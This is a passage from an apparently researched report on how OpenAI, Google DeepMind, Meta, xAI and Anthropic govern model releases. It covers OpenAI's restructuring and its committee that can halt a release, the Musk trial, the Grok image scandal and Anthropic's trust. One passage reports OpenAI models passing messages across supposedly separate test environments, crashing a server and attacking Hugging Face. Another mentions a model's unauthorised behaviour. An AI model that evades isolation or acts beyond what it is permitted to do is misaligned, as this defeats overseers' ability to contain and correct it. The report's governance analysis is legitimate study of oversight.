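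OpenAI also lost staff outside its safety teams. Murati and McGrew, who had been involved in refusing compute to the Superalignment team, both left in September 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate would be easier to interpret alongside the turnover among OpenAI's other researchers over the same months and the number of safety researchers the company hired. Departures are also a poor way to rank labs, since safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026, as *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported.

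The resignations probably weakened resistance inside OpenAI. Sutskever's absence is the best-documented example, because people who knew the team said it had lost someone who could win arguments over compute. The evidence is thinner for the others who left. Some of their colleagues continued similar research elsewhere in the company, and none of the accounts describes a release that went ahead because a particular person had gone.

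Leaving also gave people some influence they had lacked as employees. OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's internal requests for months, but it withdrew the threat to cancel equity within days of Vox's report, when senators and future recruits could read about the embarrassing terms. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI but regretted not leaving sooner.

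## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's conversion and the committee that can halt a release

While safety researchers were leaving OpenAI in the autumn of 2024, its leaders were preparing to end the nonprofit's control over the business. They dropped that part of the plan in 2025 under pressure from two state attorneys general. They also confirmed in writing that a committee of the nonprofit's directors could stop the release of any model.

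### The plan to end nonprofit control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI is based.

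Under the plan OpenAI set out in December, a new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's only say over which models the company released would have been its votes as a minority shareholder.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise letters from Not For Private Gain that urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The department has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but the two officials were the opponents OpenAI had most reason to take seriously, since either could have gone to court over the charity's assets. The campaigners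 probably helped by making the legal case in public, though nobody has shown how much.

The attorneys general negotiated the details over the following months, and OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The table compares the structures, based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group opposed the plan, but it took most of the terms in the table from OpenAI's own filings and announcements.

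| Issue | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security matters |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
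| AGI, once built | Nonprofit would govern it | No provision | No special right for the nonprofit |
| Promise to assist a rival close to AGI | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Company adopts the Charter |

The promise in the last row is the merge-and-assist clause that Dario Amodei fought to preserve in 2019. It survived, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company's certificate of incorporation omits it, so it does not legally bind the company.

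### What the Foundation owns and controls

At the conversion, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, and Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, not from the size of its stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors and the power to remove any of them.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Investors would therefore have to be nearly unanimous to remove a director who put safety ahead of their returns.

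The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board could give up its Class N stock, and with it the right to appoint directors. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers will continue after the sale.

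### What the committee may order

The Safety and Security Committee predates the conversion. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made it an independent committee of the nonprofit's board in September 2024, with four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

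The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes three powers of the committee. It oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It has "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions relating to safety and security. It can also require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

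That last phrase matters because OpenAI's management writes the thresholds. If a model scores just below the High threshold for biological weapons, the framework requires no special safeguards. The committee can still demand them or stop the launch if it thinks the tests were too easy, without having to show that anyone broke a rule or that the model reached a threshold.

The committee's power over earlier stages is harder to determine. It oversees development as well as deployment, and a "mitigation measure" could include an order to stop testing an unreleased model on an insecure system. But two documents that define its powers in more detail are not public: a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, and a contract in which the company grants the approval right, "consistent with current practice" before the conversion. Outsiders do not know what that practice was.

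OpenAI has also not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Kolter interpreted the phrase broadly in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), saying the committee would consider the whole range of issues that widely used AI systems raise, not just existential risks. These could include a chatbot that harms its users' mental health or a model that helps someone build a weapon.

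The definition also determines which duty the commercial company's directors have. On safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, they can consider profit. A launch date is both a commercial and a safety matter, so a board that treated it as mainly commercial could avoid the stricter duty.

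#### What the committee is told

Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees. He also receives all the information regularly shared with the commercial directors and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. He should therefore know as much as they do, but the agreement does not require the company's testers to send him raw results or warnings that management has not passed to the directors. Employees can try to reach the committee directly, as the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did by letter.

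The agreement also entitles the Foundation to reasonable access to the company's research, models and employees without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, its board decides. The Foundation could use this right to give the committee its own technical staff. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members were all part-time directors. If the committee lacks such staff, the Foundation's board has apparently not insisted on getting them.

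### Who can enforce the terms

California's agreement is between the state's attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, and they can take disputes under it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the agreement alone, but OpenAI and a future attorney general could agree to end it.

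Jennings issued a statement of no objection, with similar conditions. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Both attorneys general can also act against the Foundation's directors for breaching their duties to the charity, which could in principle include failing, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. Proving why directors failed to act would be difficult, especially if they had read the test results and recorded a plausible reason for allowing the release.

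OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to an amendment that materially reduces the Foundation's rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review transactions that require this notice, but the clause does not cover experts to check a model's test results. Members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The agreement does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, which would know most about a disputed release.

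CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about the safeguards were unanswered. OpenAI did not respond when the outlet asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. These reports could answer some of the questions, but OpenAI had not published the first one by September 2026.

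### Musk's attempt to undo the conversion

Elon Musk went to court to reverse the conversion, which the attorneys general had not done, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, Bloomberg reported. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning to profit, and that the two men had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought up to $134 billion from the defendants, according to Local News Matters, and wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

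Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk attached no conditions to his donations and that the company needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into two phases. An advisory jury would first consider whether the defendants were liable, and she alone would then decide on remedies. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

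The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) confirms that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it, so the verdict neither vindicates the conversion nor supports Musk's accusation that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his reason, that the precedent would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving". These reports do not establish that he filed the appeal.

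The dismissal left the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission. The trial also produced the best evidence so far of what the Safety and Security Committee does, because Kolter had to testify about it.

### When the safety group and the chief executive disagree

A release decision passes from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, and the committee can then intervene. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the first two stages. By September 2026 the company had not updated it to show that the committee now belonged to a separate Foundation or that it could halt a release within the thresholds. The advisory group's stage also has less legal backing than the others. OpenAI can be penalised under Californian law for failing to comply with its other safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, but that document leaves out the group's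 responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

If OpenAI's advisory group found before a planned release that users could get around a model's safeguards against biological weapons, it could recommend three more weeks of work. Altman could still approve the release if he believed that the flaw was minor and that the company could fix it after launch. The advisory group would have no further power to stop the release.

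The committee can stop the release if it learns of the disagreement in time. Kolter will see the advisory group's recommendation if management gives it to the commercial board. If Altman's summary mentions only that the safeguards passed review, Kolter may have to ask for the underlying report. The committee could then let the launch proceed, order the three weeks of work, or hold the model until it is satisfied.

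If Altman released the model anyway, the company would breach its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation's board could replace the company's directors with new ones, who could dismiss him, or an attorney general could sue. Either remedy would take longer than launching a model, though OpenAI could later withdraw a model that ran only on its own servers.

The committee can halt a release, but the agreements give it no power to order one. If the advisory group recommends release and Altman refuses because he thinks the model is unsafe, his refusal stands unless the commercial board overrules or replaces him.

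### The delays on record

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the trial transcript.

This is good evidence that the committee had used its power, because Kolter was under oath and company records could contradict him. But the published testimony omits the models' names and the length of the delays, and he had a reason to present his committee as effective. He also described requests for delay, which are milder than an order to halt. The company may have complied because it respected the committee's authority or because the delays barely disrupted its plans.

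The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. If a committee refuses to finish its review until it gets better data, it can give testers the time they lacked with GPT-4o without voting to halt a model.

Outsiders cannot credit the committee with OpenAI's best-known delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown of Astra in August 2026. On 28 September the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns raised by its own researchers. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). This is a rare public case in which staff objections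 delayed a release, but it is not evidence that the committee acted. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it also had a reason to publicise its caution.

The committee's role in more troubling cases is just as unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, which the group read as requiring protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The committee could have halted the release under either reading, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee considered the question.

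The breach of Hugging Face that summer tested the committee's access to information. OpenAI's models had been exchanging messages across supposedly separate test environments since May. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised against stopping it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

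OpenAI has announced that the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee could not have intervened, however broad its powers. If Kolter knew in June, his committee's failure to stop the tests would be more serious. A dated list of what the committee received between May and July would show which of these happened.

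### Overlapping directors and a growing stake

When OpenAI completed its conversion, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board, including the other three members of the four-member committee. This overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove commercial directors much less useful, because if the commercial board ignored an order to halt a model, most of the Foundation's directors would have to judge a decision they had made as commercial directors.

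Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the Foundation. In July 2026 it instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both the Foundation's board and the commercial board. Not For Private Gain noted that each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. The commercial board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, worked on the method of training models from human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He attends meetings of the commercial board as a nonvoting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from all model evaluations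 and all matters related to OpenAI. The Foundation did not announce any recusal from the committee's work.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition of two directors who serve only the Foundation. California's agreement requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, but it could equally mean a director in office at the deadline. California would have little reason to object, since Christiano adds more technical knowledge than reshuffling the existing directors would have.

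If the other members have not changed, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the commercial board. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, but under a simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three to vote with them to halt a release. Those three also owe their duty to the mission alone when they act on the committee, so they have no conflicting legal duties in a safety decision. They may still find it hard to block a product when they also discuss the company's revenue as members of its commercial board.

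The Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. At the conversion, a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it later planned to spend in a year. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only rule should forbid the committee from protecting the Foundation's investment, but a director could sincerely argue that more money for medical research also serves the mission.

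At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the commercial company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. But if the Foundation's directors see safety as mainly the company's job, they are unlikely to hire people to check the company's work.

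The settlement still gave the public more protection than the December 2024 plan would have. The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it was stronger than earlier proposals that left the nonprofit mainly to distribute grants. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, found the outcome better than he had expected, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Hedley saw the committee's power to halt deployments as one of two "silver linings".

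The comparison with the old structure is closer. The nonprofit's board now controls less, but two attorneys general monitor how it uses that control and can go to court over specific promises. The committee's power may also be easier to use than the directors' power to dismiss Altman in 2023. Delaying one model by a few weeks threatens employees' jobs and shares far less than his dismissal did, which may be why Kolter met no resistance. There is no public case of the committee blocking a model that OpenAI needed to keep up with a rival or complete a share sale.

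## 2023 to 2026: Google, Meta and xAI under a parent company or controlling founder

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can order managers to hold back a model. Their staff test models and managers review the results, but someone who loses an argument over a release can appeal only to more senior executives and, in the end, to whoever controls the shareholders' votes.

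Google, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares these frameworks with those of nine other developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting control | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% | Elon Musk holds about 82% at SpaceX, xAI's parent |
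| Internal review | Councils of employees | Senior managers | Unnamed "risk owners" |
| Safety framework | Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, current version from June 2026 |
| Who could set it aside | Google's management | Zuckerberg | Musk |

### Google DeepMind

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, who had failed two years earlier to win DeepMind more independence from Google, became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. The larger lab built the Gemini models, which many Google products depend on. Google's management probably has more reason to listen to Hassabis's objections than before, but he is also responsible for delivering those models on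 time. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can overrule him.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If tests suggest a model is close to one, staff draw up a response plan, which internal councils review. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the council on AGI safety. The councils' members work for the company, and no public account describes them blocking a release that management wanted.

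Google's best-known release dispute was about the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. A fuller technical report followed later that month. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it assessed its most capable models. It said it had tested the model before launch and that the release was experimental, so full documentation could wait. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise.

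The critics identified no skipped test or resulting harm, so the episode is evidence of late disclosure, not of an unsafe release. But if Google is right about what it promised, a lab can postpone a model's safety report by calling the model experimental, even while millions of people use it.

#### The weapons pledge

Google's staff once had enough influence to win a new commitment from the company. In 2018, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract expire and published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

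In February 2025 Google removed that pledge, along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate to support national security. Hassabis had reportedly sought a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind. He may have changed his mind or defended a decision he could not prevent. The internal discussion could settle the question, but Google has not published it.

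Later protests achieved less than the one in 2018. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The next month, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end military access to its technology and create a new body to prevent such use. Google kept its military business and later dropped the pledge. In 2025 some of DeepMind's London staff tried to unionise, partly in response.

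Google may have conceded in 2018 because Maven was a small contract, but by 2024 government cloud sales had become an important business. It may also have learned that it could dismiss protesters without losing many other employees. Either way, the staff had no power to enforce the promise they had won, so management could withdraw it seven years later.

### Meta

Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, so the board cannot hold him to the company's safety framework for long if he disagrees. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that the company funds, reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and has no power over the release of AI models.

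In the Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk of catastrophe through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to keep a high-risk model inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Under the framework, researchers assess the risk and senior decision-makers review their assessment. Zuckerberg could overrule those decision-makers or tell them to rewrite the framework.

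#### New leaders and LeCun's departure

Meta changed most of its AI leadership after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in spring 2025. In June it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, became the division's chief scientist in July. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October. In November Yann LeCun, who had founded the company's AI research lab in 2013, announced he was leaving to start his own company.

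LeCun's departure from Meta is weak evidence of a conflict over safety. He thought large language models could not lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had also long dismissed warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Meta lost a prominent scientist who was willing to disagree with it in public, but he had not been pressing the company for stricter tests.

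LeCun was a leading advocate of open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. LeCun had not yet announced his departure, so it did not cause this change. Safety may have been one reason, but a company that spends billions on a model also has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors.

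#### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg has given one example of putting safety ahead of speed. In September 2026 he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added. The article does not give the original launch date, describe the problem Meta found or name anyone who asked for the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff persuaded Zuckerberg, whether he acted on his own, or whether the product was not ready.

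Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, which Dario Amodei had proposed a few days earlier with support from Sam Altman and Musk. He argued that each lab had the responsibility and incentive to develop its models at a safe pace, and that a lab that caused harm would face "significant liability". He also wrote that companies should commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. Later that month he again opposed an industry-wide slowdown but accepted that individual companies could pause over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

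His chief scientist, Zhao, had taken a different view of competition. In July, Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Zhao wrote that frontier labs were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence.

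Zuckerberg and Zhao did not directly contradict each other, because Zuckerberg's September post responded to Amodei's proposal and the July statement asked only for the option to slow down later. But the signatories argued that competition puts companies under intense pressure not to slow down alone, while Zuckerberg cited Muse as evidence that a company can slow down alone. Meta's position is Zuckerberg's, and Zhao has no formal way to change it.

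### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to a PBC. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact each year and to publish a report. By May 2024 xAI had reportedly given up that status, within months of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. At the 2026 trial of his later suit, he said operating as a for-profit "creates some safety risk" for an AI company. When OpenAI's lawyer asked if xAI had that risk too, Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

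xAI bought X, Musk's social media company, in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out Musk's control after the sale. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the directors, and his share of the total vote lets him choose the rest. Other shareholders could all vote against him and still lose.

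#### A framework without numbers

In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a version of its chatbot, Grok. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

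xAI (2026) dropped both numbers from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. It promised to go ahead with a model only if it found the risks "acceptable", after adding a margin of safety, and it made evaluations a precondition for public release. It did not say who decides what is acceptable. The framework's governance section is two sentences long and names no committee or officer.

The honesty threshold was so lenient that dropping it made little difference. The biology and chemistry threshold was more useful because employees could check whether Grok met it. A tester who found that Grok answered 3 of 20 restricted questions could have reported a breach of the old rule under California's SB 53. The tester would now have a harder time proving that managers were wrong to call the same result acceptable.

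#### Grok's image tool

In late 2025 xAI's staff and Musk disagreed over limits on the images that Grok could make. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users create illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people.

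At a meeting with staff in the weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about limits on the image tool, according to a source quoted in Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Around that time, three people who had worked on safety announced that they were leaving, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. Gold does not report that any of them gave the meeting as a reason, though the timing suggests a connection.

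In December xAI built its image editing tools into X, and users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that in the 11 days from 29 December Grok made 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal.

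xAI then limited image generation to paying users. X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing in places where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. American users could still make them in the app after the announcement, Siddiqui and colleagues found. xAI also advertised new safety jobs. By then, California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission had opened investigations.

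Most of the sources on the internal dispute are anonymous, though the Washington Post also obtained company documents, and xAI gave neither outlet a substantive answer. It is clearer that the staff warnings did not stop the launch and that the new limits came only after a public outcry. xAI had a commercial reason to resist the limits, because average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. SpaceX later warned investors that Grok's less restricted modes could bring lawsuits and penalties, and disclosed that regulators had previously cut off its access to certain markets.

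#### The departures and a lawsuit

Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*). Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, announced his exit a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu. Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, left in March. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*).

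Musk attributed some of the exits to a restructuring meant to improve "speed of execution". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, two former employees blamed xAI's attitude to safety. One of them said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", which is an exaggeration, since xAI had a small safety team. Neither explanation necessarily applies to every founder. Ba publicly thanked Musk and said he would stay close as a friend of the team, so he is a poor example of a protest resignation.

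Devin Kim, an engineer who led research tooling for Grok, accuses Ba in a lawsuit of being the obstacle to safety. Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His lawyers claim that Ba ignored Musk's direction to obey the law and set up safety processes, and tried to avoid European safety tests required for Grok Code 1. They also claim that Ba would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026).

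No court had tested these claims when Kim filed suit in June 2026. They conflict with the former employees' description of Musk as the main opponent of safeguards, though he could have wanted legally required tests and still disliked limits on sexual content. If Kim is right, even a founder with complete control could not be sure that his instructions would reach the people who tested the models. In that case, an independent committee might have helped Musk by telling him that a manager was ignoring his instructions.

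### Whether founder control protects safety

One argument for founder control is that a founder whom investors cannot dismiss can delay a profitable product. Zuckerberg has used this freedom for other purposes, spending tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many shareholders objected. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports an investor group's complaint that SpaceX's filing omitted Musk's remark about rebuilding xAI. The group was worried about the value of xAI's assets, but it could do little more than write a letter because investors other than Musk held so few votes.

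Examples of founders using this freedom for safety are much harder to find. The best is the Muse delay, but the evidence for it is Zuckerberg's own account, and there is no evidence that investors opposed it. Musk reportedly used his authority at xAI to push for fewer restrictions. Page and Brin could outvote Alphabet's other shareholders, but they have no known role in the disputes over Gemini's documentation or the weapons pledge. Founder control increases the influence of one person's judgement, whether that person is cautious or not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place and xAI down from fourth to seventh, although both companies have a controlling founder.

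Critics of founder control say it removes the last internal check on a release. At Meta and xAI it does remove any formal veto, since nobody can hold back a model for long if the founder insists on releasing it. Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk's terms in 2017 because they feared giving one person that kind of power over OpenAI. The criticism applies less clearly to Google, where Page and Brin would have to act together and Pichai runs the company day to day.

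Employees at all three companies can still warn managers, refuse work, resign or report a danger to the authorities. These checks are weaker than a veto, but founders depend on skilled staff, just as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The checks seem to have been weakest at xAI, where a safety team of two or three people was unlikely to be able to check every new feature and could lose most of its experience if a few people resigned.

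Outsiders know much less about these disputes than about OpenAI's, and have no testimony comparable to Mira Murati's on a disputed safety review or Zico Kolter's on requests to delay a model. Google's councils may have stopped several dangerous releases without outsiders learning of it, and Meta's managers may have argued for months over Muse. Minutes of a Google council meeting, or Meta's original schedule for Muse with the reasons for each change, would be better evidence than anything either company has published. For xAI, Kim's lawsuit could produce internal messages and sworn answers about who ignored whose instructions.

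## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic's trust, founders' votes and safety policy

Anthropic divides control between two groups, whereas one founder can outvote everyone else at Meta and xAI. Anthropic's co-founders, who left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leaders, hold a narrow majority of votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no shares in the company, elects most of the directors. Neither power lets its holders decide whether a particular model goes on sale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the rules for that decision, and the company can rewrite the policy.

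### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It had created a special class of shares, Class T, for the trust when it closed a fundraising round earlier that year. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to prevent them from having any financial interest in the company.

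The company's founders helped select the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The short terms give the group a lot of power over each member, because the others can decline to re-elect a trustee they find difficult.

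The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Only one of the five, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed to sell shares. Lichtenberg lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

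None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance experience may be enough for choosing directors, which is the trust's main task. The lack of a safety research background is a weakness if trustees have to judge for themselves whether a model's test results are alarming, though since April 2026 they have been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

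#### How its power grew

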